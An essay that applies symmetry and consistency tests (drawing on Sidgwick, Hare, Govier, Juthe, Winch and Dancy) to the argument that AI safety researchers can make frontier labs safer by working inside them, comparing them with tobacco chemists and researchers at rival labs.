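# Symmetry tests for the claim "I will make it safer from the inside"

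## The "safer from the inside" argument and the symmetry test

A symmetry test takes an argument that someone makes in their own favour and asks whether it would still persuade if another person in a similar position made it. Many people who fear advanced AI work for the companies that build it, and they often defend this choice with the insider argument, which holds that joining or staying in a harmful or risky enterprise is right because one will make it safer from within. A chemist at a cigarette maker or an engineer at a weapons laboratory could make the same argument. A listener who accepts it from the AI researcher but rejects it from the chemist needs a reason for the difference.

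In late 2025, Joe Carlsmith explained such a choice in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, where he came to lead a team that studied the risks of transformative AI. He was leaving to help design the character of Claude, the model made by Anthropic, which is one of the frontier labs (companies, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that develop the most capable general AI models). He put the probability that transformative AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. He thought that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of playing an important role in such a catastrophe, and that no private company should be in a position to impose that risk on everyone alive. He took the job anyway because he thought working there might be the best way he could help.

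One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Another replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections and the answers differently. Breaking the argument into steps makes it easier to see where they disagree.

### The premises

A safety researcher who uses the insider argument is committed to something like this:

1. Someone will build the product anyway, whether or not I join.
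2. My work inside the company will make the product safer.
3. Whoever took the job in my place would do less for safety.
4. My presence adds little harm.
5. Therefore I may join.

The insider argument relies heavily on premise 1. Carlsmith argues that the medical, economic and other ordinary benefits of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) do not currently justify the danger of developing it. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may develop it if careful developers do not. He admits that people can abuse this reasoning, and gives the example of someone who says that others will build it regardless and wants to be part of the action. Premise 1 is also a forecast, and people can change the outcome. Carlsmith supports coordinated, enforced limits that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until the science of safety is much better, and premise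 1 would be false if such limits came into force. That is why one of his critics thought he should be lobbying for a treaty. The alternative to joining a lab may be working to restrain it, so the insider argument has to show that joining is better than doing that, as well as better than staying at home.

The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives details for premise 2 in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024). It points to jobs in alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), in writing company policies for safe release, and in protecting models from theft. It argues that people in these jobs can reduce risk even if their employer increases it overall. They also have stronger models, more computing power and better information than they would have outside.

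Premise 3 concerns replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the same work if one declined it. The idea is older than the debate about AI labs. A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre discusses it in connection with the harm people do in Wall Street jobs and with the philosopher William MacAskill, who has written on replaceability and career choice. If another trader would take the same job, the harm seems a weaker reason to refuse it.

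An insider argument can treat the same researcher as both hard and easy to replace. The researcher has to be hard to replace to take credit for extra safety under premise 3, but may play down the harm under premise 4 by saying that somebody else would have done the work anyway. Both claims can be true if the likely substitute is just as productive and cares less about safety, but the researcher has to show that this holds in the particular job market. 80,000 Hours doubts that replaceability excuses much. A job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which increases the harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that the labs are short of talent and that an extra recruit therefore adds to the work done.

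The harm in premise 4 is mainly acceleration, which brings dangerous systems closer and leaves less time to prepare for them. 80,000 Hours thinks that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier labs have this effect, including jobs in sales and fundraising. Safety work can also accelerate AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has helped developers control their models. It has also arguably sped up the whole field, because a model that does what people want is a more useful product. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but grants that experts disagree about which research does. Some critics of lab work reject premise 4 altogether. The post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* says the answer to whether to work at a frontier lab is always "No", arguing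 that the labs' main output is research that hastens superhuman machines.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on a further, rarely stated assumption that doing more good than harm is enough to make a job permissible. Most people reject that assumption in at least some cases. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* uses the standard example of killing one person and using the organs to save five. It roughly estimates that benefits about 100 times larger than the harms might override the usual moral objections, with a range from 10 to 1,000 depending on one's moral theory. Where the harm is only a side effect, it suggests a ratio of two to five might be enough. Carlsmith also separates whether a job has good results from whether it is permissible. On permissibility, he relies on what he calls a reasonably strong intuition that certain people he knows at AI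 companies are right to be there. That may well be correct, but an intuition about people one knows and respects ought to be checked by considering the same claim from someone less familiar.

### "I will make it safer" and "better us than them"

Companies make an argument that sounds similar to the individual's. They say that someone is going to build this technology and that they are more careful than the others, so it is better that they build it. This argument recurs in the history of the frontier labs. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay from the blog Astral Codex Ten, speculates that Sam Altman of OpenAI may have thought its nonprofit structure made it preferable to DeepMind. It then says that some of OpenAI's own safety researchers left to found Anthropic, which they billed as even more safety-conscious.

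The company version has a serious case behind it. 80,000 Hours notes that a responsible lab at the frontier could set standards for the industry, share research on the most advanced systems, and give credible warnings if it found danger in its own models. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, which seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to produce similar documents within about a year. But most of these benefits depend on staying at the cutting edge, so the company has to keep developing the technology it warns about.

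Some people also object on moral grounds to backing the better of two dangerous projects. In *Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, TFD quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's account of a dispute between people who want to help the "least irresponsible" labs win and people who want to pause or ban the research. Some in the second group suspect that helping any of these labs violates a deontological bar, a moral rule that forbids an act even when its results would be good. If one company's product has a 90% chance of ending in disaster and another's has 80%, supporting the second can look like endorsing evil.

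The individual and company versions need different tests because the individual compares herself with the person who would otherwise hold her job, while the company compares itself with its competitors. Either claim can be true without the other. A lab could be the best of a bad field, for example, while a particular safety job there achieves nothing. Carlsmith believes, with some doubt, that Anthropic does more good than harm, but says this doesn't settle whether he should work there, which for him depends on whether his own work would do good.

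Some jobs make the individual version of the argument more dependent on the company version than others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful however responsible the employer is, but that the usefulness of communications work depends on how responsible the employer is. A security engineer can therefore make the individual argument almost without relying on the company's, while a press officer has to rely mostly on the company's.

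### Changing the speaker

The test has two main forms. In a rival swap, the new speaker works for a competitor in the same industry. In an industry swap, the new speaker works in another industry, usually one the tester disapproves of. The tester can run either swap on both versions of the argument.

| | Rival swap | Industry swap |
|---|---|---|
| "I will make it safer" | A safety researcher at a competing AI lab | A toxicologist at a cigarette maker |
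| "Better us than them" | The head of the competing lab | The head of an arms manufacturer |

The rival swap removes loyalty to one's own employer. The product and its dangers stay roughly the same, so if the verdict changes, the reason must be a difference between the companies or the people. Carlsmith comes close to making this swap in his essay. He feels more comfortable at Anthropic than he would at some of its competitors because he prefers its attitude to safety. But he also says he knows safety-focused people at institutions much more likely to do net harm than Anthropic, and that they seem to him right to be there. So on the individual version, he makes the same allowance for others as for himself.

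The rival swap cannot detect a bias that the whole field shares. Someone who has spent a decade among AI researchers may find the argument plausible from any of them. The industry swap removes sympathy for one's own field, but it is less precise because the product, the victims and the likely scale of harm change along with the speaker, and any of these might explain a different verdict.

The symmetry test is also easy to misapply if the tester changes the job as well as the industry. 80,000 Hours lists research and development for smoking, and weapons development, among the occupations it guesses do too much harm to be worthwhile. It also considers some safety roles at AI labs to be among the highest-impact jobs. Comparing these judgements doesn't show a double standard, because the jobs are different. A scientist who develops a more appealing cigarette corresponds to an engineer who makes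 AI models more powerful. The AI safety researcher's counterpart is someone inside the tobacco company who is trying to make its products less deadly.

80,000 Hours gives a more guarded answer for that kind of role. It considers a person who works on a factory farm for a year to publicise the conditions there or develop better welfare standards. It recommends caution and outside advice, and thinks the plan could be justified if the expected benefits were far larger than the harms, and would be more acceptable if the job did not involve hurting the animals directly. For an AI lab, these conditions become questions about how much safety a researcher adds and whether the researcher also helps build more dangerous models.

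Extreme industry swaps are popular in argument, but different examples support different answers. Alexander, in the passage that TFD quotes, mentions a Twitter poll asking whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average colleague. The example invites a refusal, even though the prisoners would be slightly better off. But 80,000 Hours cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, kept them deliberately inefficient, and used the money to protect 1,200 Jewish workers. Many people regard him as a hero. Both the guard and Schindler would be insiders in the same monstrous enterprise, so naming the enterprise does not settle whether working inside it is justified. A tester who uses only one of these examples has probably chosen the answer in advance.

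### Everyday versions of the test

People already use checks like these outside the ethics of work. Julia Galef, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, describes several in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). In her double standard test, people ask whether they are judging others by a standard they would not apply to themselves. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's 'The Scout Mindset'* repeats her example of a Democrat whose party planned to abolish the filibuster, which lets a minority in the US Senate block a vote. He imagined George W. Bush using a similar tactic to pass a war budget, and realised that he would have hated it.

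Galef's selective sceptic test applies the same idea to evidence: you ask whether a study would seem credible if it supported the other side. While writing the book, she came across a study claiming that the soldier mindset makes people successful. She looked for flaws in the method and found plenty. Then she imagined the same study with the opposite result and realised she would gladly have cited it.

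An insider needs the double standard test for the decision to take the job, and the selective sceptic test for the stories that support that decision, such as an account of how a safety team persuaded its company to delay a release. Someone who would dismiss such a story from a tobacco company as public relations should ask what makes it good evidence when it comes from an AI lab.

Sometimes there is a relevant difference between the two cases, meaning a feature that only one of them has and that justifies judging them differently. If one lab gives its safety staff the power to stop a release and its rival does not, that bears directly on premise 2, and an outsider can look into it. Special pleading means exempting oneself from a standard one applies to others, without a relevant difference. "I have thought hard about this and my motives are good" is a typical case when it stands alone, because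 the rival's employee can say it just as sincerely.

Many proposed differences are harder to classify. TFD argues that a moral prohibition on working for a dangerous company should depend on what the worker believes, because someone who sees no great danger in the product is not knowingly contributing to one. On that view, if Carlsmith and a colleague who thinks AI is harmless accepted the same offer, they would be making different moral choices, and Carlsmith, who sees the danger, would have more to justify.

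If no relevant difference turns up, the two verdicts are inconsistent. (Moral philosophers call the demand for consistency universalizability, and logicians call the technique of answering an argument with a parallel one logical analogy.) The test does not show which verdict is wrong. Galef could have resolved her inconsistency by going easier on the study she disliked. Instead she applied the stricter standard to the studies she liked and had planned to use, and dropped most of them. An AI researcher who has always despised the tobacco company's toxicologist faces the same choice, and may either turn down the lab or think better of the toxicologist.

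A person can also pass the test too easily. Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* (2023) points out that these thought experiments work only on people who truly imagine the other case. It gives the example of a child who has just hit another child and, when an adult asks how he would like being hit, says he would be fine with it.

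## The case for the test: the same argument deserves the same verdict

The child who says he would be fine with being hit exposes a real weakness in the Golden Rule, the maxim that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw a similar weakness in *The Methods of Ethics*. A man might want help with a crime and be willing to help with one in return, and the Golden Rule as usually worded would let him. The stricter principle Sidgwick found behind the maxim is the main moral argument for the symmetry test.

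### Similar people in similar circumstances

Sidgwick held that anyone who judges an action right for himself implicitly judges it right for all similar people in a similar position. Written out in full, the principle is:

> If doing X is right for A and wrong for B, there is some difference D between their cases that is a reasonable ground for judging them differently. D must be more than the fact that A and B are different people.

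A researcher may think it is acceptable for her to take a safety job at her own lab, whose product might kill a great many people, but wrong for another researcher to take the same kind of job at a rival lab. She is then claiming that the two cases differ in a morally relevant way. The difference can lie in the people as well as in their circumstances, so "I am much better at this work than she is" could qualify if it is true, but "It's different when I do it" could not.

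Sidgwick did not expect much guidance from this principle. Strictly speaking, he thought, it only puts the burden of proof on a person who treats someone else in a way he would complain about if he were treated that way himself. He saw the same limit in the law, where a judge can apply a bad rule evenly to everyone. A person who thinks nobody should work at a dangerous company satisfies the principle, and so does a person who thinks anybody with good intentions may.

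The burden of proof matters a good deal in this debate because the premises of the insider argument are mostly forecasts about what a company would do without one particular employee, and a critic can hardly ever prove such a forecast false. If the critic carries the burden, the insider nearly always wins. But once the insider has rejected the same forecasts from a researcher at a rival company, she has to explain why hers are better.

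### Hare and the chain of debtors

In the 1950s and 1960s the philosopher R. M. Hare argued that this principle belongs to the logic of moral language. Lemasters explains in *Hare on Universalizability* that moral judgements partly describe things, and descriptive words follow general rules. Someone who calls a car red has to call any other car of that colour red, and someone who calls an action right because of certain features has to say the same of any action that shares them. *Impartiality and Consistency* (1961) describes the view, common at the time, that anyone who says Jones ought to do something must also say it of Smith in the same circumstances. Some philosophers, including Alasdair MacIntyre, deny that all moral judgements work this way. Hare considered breaking the rule a logical offence, not a moral one. No moral conclusion follows from the rule alone, but it rules out holding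 certain pairs of judgements together.

In Hare's example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned. B wants to say that he ought to have A locked up for not paying. But then anyone in B's position ought to do the same, and C is in that position towards B. Since B cannot sincerely say "let C put me in prison", he has to give up his judgement about A. The argument works even if C has no intention of imprisoning B, because Hare is asking B to take A's interests into account as though they were his own, not appealing to B's fear of C.

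Lab employees can stand in a similar chain. Suppose a researcher says that people at a more reckless lab should resign, whatever good they think they are doing, because a more careful lab exists. If some third lab is more careful than hers, her argument implies that she should resign too. She can avoid this conclusion by replacing the comparison with a minimum standard of care that her lab meets and the reckless one does not. Outsiders can then check whether her lab meets it.

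Hare considered several other ways B could avoid the conclusion. B could say that he is not making a moral claim at all, just as a researcher might say that she wants the job. That is consistent, but she is no longer defending the job as right. B could also decline to judge, but if he still judges other people, he has to say what principle separates their cases from his. Or B could hold that all defaulting debtors belong in prison, himself included. Hare called such a person a fanatic and admitted that the argument could not persuade him. The equivalent person in the lab debate need not be a fanatic. Someone who accepts the insider argument from every sincere safety researcher at every lab, as Carlsmith comes close to doing, remains consistent when the tester swaps in a rival lab.

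B will most likely try to avoid the same verdict by pointing to a difference in the facts. Hare let him count only features he would still count if somebody else had them, which excludes proper names. A researcher can therefore say "because the safety team here can stop a release" but not "because this is Anthropic", and must accept the first reason from any company where it is true. Hare thought this requirement ruled out the tempting kinds of special pleading. When someone objected that no two cases are identical, he replied that we can always imagine an identical one with the roles reversed.

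He also specified that B should say what he thinks now, as himself, about a case in which he is the one facing prison, rather than predict what he would think if he were there. The same goes for an AI researcher who imagines being a tobacco chemist. After ten years at a cigarette company, she would probably believe the work was worthwhile, so she learns more by asking whether the chemist's argument convinces her today.

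The debtor example doesn't fit the insider perfectly, though. B hates the idea of prison whatever the reasons for it. But if an insider's premises are true, her presence makes people outside the company safer, and in their place she might be glad of it. So a tester also has to check whether the reasoning is good, and logicians have a technique for that.

### An argument in which nobody has a stake

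Govier (1985), in *Logical Analogies*, describes how to refute an argument by building an obviously bad one with the same core. The critic keeps whatever connects the premises to the conclusion and changes everything else. If the new argument fails and differs from the original only in inessential details, the original fails too.

Her first example comes from Penelope Leach, a British expert on child care. Leach was answering people who defended group care for children under three by saying that toddlers soon adapt to it and learn to behave. Leach applied the same argument to a thirteen-year-old girl whose mother has died and who now cooks for her younger siblings and looks after them. The girl will adapt too, and will develop after a fashion, but no one concludes that running a household is good for thirteen-year-olds. Leach said this is because "nobody has any stake in thirteen-year-olds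 running families", whereas people who make the argument about toddlers usually want very much to believe it.

AI safety researchers have a stake in the insider argument. It may justify a good salary, years of effort and the choices of their friends. Very few of them gain anything from the view that a chemist should join a cigarette maker, so they can judge her argument more impartially. This is the best reason for an industry swap. However, most people already dislike tobacco companies and may reject the chemist's argument for that reason alone. A tester who wants the effect Leach achieved should also try an industry she has no strong feelings about.

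The technique also works on arguments about evidence. Govier discusses the writer Norman Podhoretz, who argued that marijuana leads to heroin in a substantial number of cases because nearly all heroin addicts had started with marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all of them had started with water. People sometimes support the insider argument with similarly weak evidence. If a lab hires a safety team and then releases a model that harms nobody, anyone who credits the team on that evidence alone could equally credit the lab's caterers.

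### When two arguments are truly parallel

Two arguments can have matching wording without being the same argument. Govier compares two examples. In one, Joe is famous, anyone famous is rich, and so Joe is rich. In the other, Sherlock Holmes is fictional, anyone fictional is real, and so Sherlock Holmes is real. The sentences have the same structure, but most philosophers would hesitate to call these the same argument, because being fictional is not an ordinary property like being famous. Likewise, a tobacco chemist and an AI researcher can both say "I will make it safer from within" and may still be making different arguments.

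Woods and Hudak (1989), in *By Parity of Reasoning*, offer a way to check whether two arguments deserve the same verdict. In their view they do when they share a deep structure, meaning an abstract description of the points the argument depends on. They try this on Judith Jarvis Thomson's defence of abortion after rape, in which you wake up connected to an unconscious violinist who needs your kidneys to survive. They rewrite the story in general terms, so that one person depends on another to stay alive, without the second person's consent and for an uncertain time, and this severely restricts the second person's movement, privacy and income. Then they check whether pregnancy fits each part of the description. Several parts don't fit, since a pregnancy has a roughly known length and does not usually stop a woman from moving about or earning a living. They conclude that Thomson's analogy fails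 as it stands. A defender of Thomson could answer that these details were never essential. The two sides would then be arguing about which features are essential, which is at least a more definite disagreement than the one they started with.

A similar table for the insider argument might look like this:

| What the argument turns on | Tobacco chemist | AI safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The product can do grave harm | Smoking kills many smokers | Advanced AI might kill everyone |
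| Production goes on regardless | Other firms sell cigarettes | Other labs build AI |
| The insider reduces the harm | She removes toxins from the smoke | He finds dangerous behaviour in models |
| A substitute would do less | The next chemist cares only about sales | The next hire cares only about performance |
| The insider adds little harm | Cleaner smoke might reassure smokers | Better-behaved models might speed up the field |

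Woods and Hudak call an analogy soft when some of the descriptions have no counterpart or fit only to a degree. The top row is soft because the deaths from smoking are certain and fall mainly on smokers, while the AI catastrophe is uncertain and would fall on everybody. The bottom row fits closely. But a dissimilarity breaks the parallel only if it affects whether the conclusion follows, so someone who points to the top row still has to explain why the difference makes the researcher's job more acceptable than the chemist's. A critic could say that it makes the researcher's job less acceptable.

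In *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, Juthe (2008) argues that two arguments are parallel when every element that decides the merit of one has a counterpart in the other. They need not share a logical form, as the usual view requires. He takes an example from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which a general accepts three statements: if the enemy is advancing in overwhelming strength, the army must withdraw or be wiped out; it must not be wiped out; and it must not withdraw, because that would let down its allies. The general concludes that the enemy is not advancing in overwhelming strength. Mackie used this absurd inference against an argument for the existence of God whose stated premises he was prepared to accept. Juthe thinks the parallel shows that the argument about God has a false hidden premise, even if nobody can identify it.

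A lab employee could make the general's mistake directly, by reasoning that she would have to leave if the product were truly dangerous, that she cannot let her colleagues down, and that the product must therefore be safe. The example is also relevant to more careful insiders, who assume without saying so that a net benefit makes the job permissible. A tester who grants the chemist all her premises and still thinks she should refuse the job probably does not believe that assumption, in which case the tester cannot use it to defend the AI researcher.

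The tester should really grant the premises. According to Juthe, the strength of a refutation depends on how clearly the two arguments are parallel, how clearly the premises of the second are true, and how clearly its conclusion is false. The tobacco argument is often weak on the truth of its premises. Many people reject the chemist's argument because they doubt that she would make cigarettes any safer. That doubt is about her prospects, so it can't be used to judge an AI researcher, whose prospects may be better. To test the reasoning, the tester should suppose that the chemist's work would save lives.

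A successful parallel shows that an argument is bad, but the argument's conclusion may still be true. Juthe imagines someone who says that there are probably no moral principles because rational people cannot agree on what they are. People also fail to agree on the exact heights of mountains, yet mountains have heights. So the argument is bad, although there might still be no moral principles. Likewise, a researcher whose insider argument fails may have another good reason to take the job.

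Parallels can also support an argument, as Juthe points out. Most people would approve of an engineer who joined a careless chemical manufacturer to make its plants less likely to explode. Her argument seems good, and it is at its core much the same as the chemist's and the AI researcher's. This is some evidence that the insider argument can be sound, and that people who reject it in the tobacco case are reacting to something more specific.

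Juthe cites psychological studies in which people found analogies within one domain more reasonable than analogies between distant ones. He also cites research in which audiences thought speakers were less ethical and less competent when they rebutted an opponent by analogy than when they made the same point directly, at least when the analogy also belittled the opponent. Both findings are reasons to start with the rival swap, since an AI researcher will find it harder to dismiss a comparison with another AI researcher. If the other person is likely to answer every comparison with "that's not the same thing", Juthe thinks it better to make them state a general principle. An insider could say, for instance, when it is right to work for a company that might cause a catastrophe. Her answer will then apply to the rival and the chemist without anyone having to mention them.

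### From two verdicts to a consistent view

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar combine the moral and the logical ideas in a model they call moral consistency reasoning (2012). They mean it to describe both how people resolve conflicts between their judgements and how they should. They call two responses to similar cases inconsistent when the responses would lead to incompatible actions if the cases were a single case.

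Their main illustration is a true story from the Second World War. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed snow-blind and near death at a family's door. The family began to nurse him. The mother admired him, but she knew the Nazis would murder them all if they found out, and she said with great reluctance that it would be madness not to hand him over. Her son Marius then asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. The thought of another family giving up Marius repelled her. She could find no difference that mattered between him and Jan, and the family decided they had to do all they could to save Jan.

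The model breaks this kind of thinking into five steps:

1. A person reacts quickly to each of two cases.
2. She notices, on reflection, that the cases look alike and that her reactions differ.
3. She feels the inconsistency, because no difference she can think of seems to matter.
4. She either revises the verdict she is less sure of or proposes a new difference that would let her keep both.
5. If she has proposed a difference, she checks it against a new case and starts again.

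Marius's mother stopped at step 4 and changed her verdict on Jan. She would have been just as consistent if she had said that the Oslo family should give up her son, but she was much surer that they should not.

Peter Singer's argument about famine goes on to step 5. Most people think they must rescue a child from a nearby pond even if it ruins their clothes, yet feel no duty to spend the same amount of money on a starving child abroad. One possible difference is that only the passer-by can save the drowning child, while many people could help the starving one. Singer tests this by adding other people around the pond who do nothing. If the passer-by must still go in, the number of possible rescuers doesn't justify treating the two cases differently.

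Kumar and May's *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* gives some reason to trust this process. It lists consistency reasoning among three kinds of reasoning that can improve people's attitudes, on matters such as charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* reports that judgements about imaginary cases shift with arbitrary details, such as the order in which people meet the cases, and that even professional philosophers are prone to this. A tester can guard against the effect of order by starting with the chemist on one occasion and with the AI researcher on another.

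Suppose that a tester who works in AI now goes through the steps.

The tester disapproves when a chemist joins a cigarette maker to remove toxins from the smoke, but approves when a safety researcher joins a frontier lab to find dangerous behaviour in its models.

**Step 2.** She supposes that both will reduce the harm and that their likely replacements would not. The two now have the same reasons for taking their jobs, but she has given them opposite verdicts.

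**Step 3.** This bothers her. She would have told the chemist that he was making a deadly business look respectable, but she has never said that to her colleague.

**Step 4.** She proposes a difference between the two cases instead of thinking better of the chemist or worse of the researcher. She says AI promises enormous benefits, while cigarettes offer very little.

**Step 5.** To change only the benefits, she imagines a lab that is just as dangerous but whose models are good only for entertainment. She finds that she would still approve of a safety researcher there, so the benefits of AI were not what made her approve of her colleague. If she agrees with Carlsmith that the ordinary benefits do not currently justify the danger, she had little right to rely on them anyway.

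So she returns to step 4 and suggests another difference, that the safety researcher might help prevent a catastrophe while the chemist makes a lethal product slightly less lethal. She tests this with a new case, a chemist whose redesigned cigarette would kill half as many smokers without attracting any new ones. If she approves of him, the amount of harm an insider prevents does seem to matter to her. She can still disapprove of the first chemist, who prevents very little. But she now needs evidence that her colleague at the lab prevents a great deal, which she didn't ask for when she approved of his job in step 1.

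## The case against the test: no two cases are the same

The tester who compared her colleague with the chemist dropped the first difference she proposed when a new case showed that it had not influenced her judgment. No two jobs are exactly alike, so a less scrupulous tester could have kept proposing differences until one let her keep the verdict she wanted. Some philosophers think the test therefore has very little force.

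### If any difference will do

Lemasters reports that in 1968 the philosopher Don Locke argued that Hare's demand for consistency reduces to the "shattering triviality" that cases are alike unless they are different. A person who judges two cases differently has to give a reason, but Hare set no limit on what can be a reason. Locke imagined a man named Nimrod Q. Poindexter who says that he should rule because everyone named Nimrod Q. Poindexter should rule. Poindexter has given a reason, which is all that logic requires. Hare would object that a name is morally irrelevant, but Locke replied that this brings a moral judgement into what Hare had presented as pure logic.

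Locke also gave a more serious example, the divine right of kings. Its believers held that whoever God appoints should reign, which is a sincere moral principle and makes an exception of one person. The founder of an AI lab holds a similar view if he believes that only one company can be trusted with superintelligence and that his is the one.

Bennett (1960), in *Moral Argument*, had already answered a version of this objection. He admitted that nobody can be forced to lose such an argument. Suppose a researcher says that her friend was wrong to join a rival lab, because it is wrong to work for a company whose product might cause a catastrophe. A tester points out that her own lab is such a company. She replies that the rival also opposes regulation. The tester asks what she would think if her own lab had lobbied against a bill, and she adds that the rival's founder is arrogant. Bennett thought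 people should be allowed to revise their principles like this, because a sincerely held principle can be hard to put into words. But sooner or later the researcher may have to choose between accepting a verdict she finds embarrassing and citing a difference she doesn't think matters. Bennett's own example is a man who can keep condemning an action only if he treats the skin colour of the person who did it as relevant. Nobody has proved his judgement false, but he will withdraw it if he is honest.

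Bennett described a second kind of embarrassment, in which the speaker honestly accepts the principle but knows that the audience will not. A critic of a socialist government might think he is relying on principles everyone shares, then discover that his criticism works only if he appeals to conservative ones. An insider might discover that her defence of her job depends on the belief that her country must build superintelligence first. She may be right, but many people who liked "I will make it safer" would not have accepted that belief.

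*The non-trivializability of universalizability* (1969) replies more directly to people who tailor a reason to themselves, arguing that such reasons usually lack the specificity or relevance a reason needs. Some reasons that seem to pick out one person are comparative, so they apply to others in proportion. "I am the best person in the world at finding deception in models" describes only one researcher, but the second-best then has nearly as strong a reason to take the same job at a rival.

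Locke was right that consistency alone cannot defeat Poindexter. The test works only if the people using it, or their audience, have some honest views about what matters. The philosopher Rabinowicz has proposed a version of the principle that avoids relevance, but a tester comparing two real jobs can hardly do without it.

### Captain Vere and Billy Budd

Peter Winch's 1965 objection is more radical, because he denied that two people who reach opposite verdicts must be able to point to any difference. His example, which Vaughan (2025) retells in *Moral Particulars in Literature*, comes from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*. Claggart, a malicious officer on a warship, falsely accuses the sailor Billy Budd of inciting mutiny. Budd, too outraged to speak, strikes Claggart and kills him. Captain Vere has to try him. Natural justice favours mercy, because Claggart provoked Budd with a lie, but military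 law requires a death sentence, and Vere condemns him.

Winch imagined himself in Vere's place and found that he could not have done what Vere did. He did not think this was because Vere had missed something, and he still believed that Vere had acted rightly. Winch concluded that if A says something is the right thing for him to do, and B says it is the wrong thing for her to do in a relevantly similar situation, both can be correct. Thomas (1997), in *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, quotes Winch's warning that it does not follow that an action is right merely because the person doing it thinks so.

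Thomas finds the case compelling even though he believes that moral reasons are impartial. He discusses David Wiggins's suggestion that people can agree about all the values at stake and still have no single correct way to act on them, because some values cannot be measured against each other. Thomas prefers to say that the agent's own point of view helps determine what the agent has most reason to do. He connects this with moral rules against doing certain things to people, which seem to depend on the relation between the agent and the victim.

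The best reply is that Winch's example does contain a difference between Winch and Vere. Sidgwick's principle covers people who are alike in nature as well as circumstances. If something in Winch's character made it impossible for him to condemn Budd, the same verdict should hold for anyone with that character, and a different one may hold for people like Vere. Bessemans (2012), in *Universalizability in Moral Judgments*, agrees with Winch that the kind of person someone is matters, but finds Winch's own judgement inconsistent. As Vaughan notes, Vere thinks anyone in his position should do as he does, so he would not accept that Winch's verdict is equally correct. *On Moral Dilemmas* (2003) denies that Winch's examples show the principle to be idle. The dispute is still open. *A Renewed Objection Of Universalisability* (2006) maintains that nobody has refuted Winch, and *Figuring Things Out,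 Morally Speaking* (2021) concludes that the principle of treating like cases alike survives only "in a sense".

People in AI often say something that sounds like Winch, such as "I could not do this job, but you may." If the speaker means that she would hate the work or be bad at it, she is describing a difference between herself and her friend, which the test allows for. But she may mean that the job is wrong and that she doesn't blame her friend for taking it, in which case "you may" means "I forgive you". Lemasters describes a similar disagreement about a pacifist who says that he ought not to fight but cannot condemn responsible people who do. Alasdair MacIntyre thought the pacifist was making a moral judgement about himself alone. Locke, discussing a similar case, pointed out that a person can judge someone's choice to be wrong, understand why he made it, and decline to blame him.

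The remark is a true example of Winch's exception only if the speaker sees the same dangers and benefits as her friend, can find no relevant difference between the two of them, and concludes that she must refuse while her friend is right to accept. That may be possible. But the exception covers only what people conclude about their own actions. It can protect someone who refuses a job and respects those who take it. It doesn't help the insider who says "I may work at a dangerous company, but the chemist may not", because the second half is a judgement about somebody else. It also doesn't apply to factual premises, such as whether a safety team will make a model less dangerous, because their truth doesn't depend on who is deliberating.

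### When the same feature counts both ways

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, thinks that a feature which counts in favour of an action in one case can count against it in another, a view he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Moral reasons can change in the same way. Being considerate usually makes an action better, but it is no reason to wipe the sweat from a torturer's brow.

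This is a serious problem for the table in the previous section, which matched the chemist's case with the AI researcher's row by row. Even if every row fitted, Dancy would deny that the verdicts had to match. Suppose both companies advertise their safety teams. The advertising gives the public useful information if the team can stop a release, but it misleads them if the company ignores the team, and then anyone who joins the team helps to mislead them.

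Dancy also distinguishes a reason from the conditions that allow it to be a reason. If I promised to do something, my promise is a reason to do it. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is not a further reason, but if somebody had, the promise might not count. Similarly, in the insider argument, "I would find dangerous behaviour in the models" is a reason to take the job only if somebody with authority would act on the findings. A tester who compares only the reasons that two insiders give will miss such a condition, and may call two arguments equal when one of them gives no reason to take the job.

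However, Dancy accepts that if a feature counts for one action and against another, something must explain the change. He also says everyone agrees that two cases deserve different verdicts only if they differ in some relevant way. Philosophers disagree about what a person must provide to justify the different verdicts. A generalist, who thinks moral judgement depends on principles, may demand a principle that separates the cases. A particularist may ask only for a reason, and some philosophers would accept that a difference exists even if nobody can say what it is. A tester can therefore ask what changes between the chemist and the AI researcher without demanding a general principle. *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* describes this kind of reasoning, in which people compare particular cases directly instead of applying a generalisation to both.

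For a particularist, the chemist's case shows what might matter at the lab, but the tester still has to check whether it does. If the chemist's employer used his work mainly to reassure smokers, a researcher should find out how her lab would use hers rather than assume it would do the same.

The weak point of this objection is that it leaves room for special pleading. Dancy concedes that a person acting in bad faith can always find some difference between his own case and a plain duty. He recommends looking again, as hard as one can, and asking whether one is really so different from other people. He admits that this method is fallible, but says principles are too. But a researcher who wants a job will still want it when she looks again. She would do better to consider the chemist first, decide which facts about his employer matter, and write them down before she examines her own.

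### Accepting the chemist's argument too

A consistent person can still be badly wrong, like Hare's fanatic, who would go to prison himself rather than spare his debtor. Someone who disapproves of the chemist and approves of the AI researcher may have one verdict right. If she makes her verdicts consistent by changing the right one, the test has left her with two wrong verdicts instead of one.

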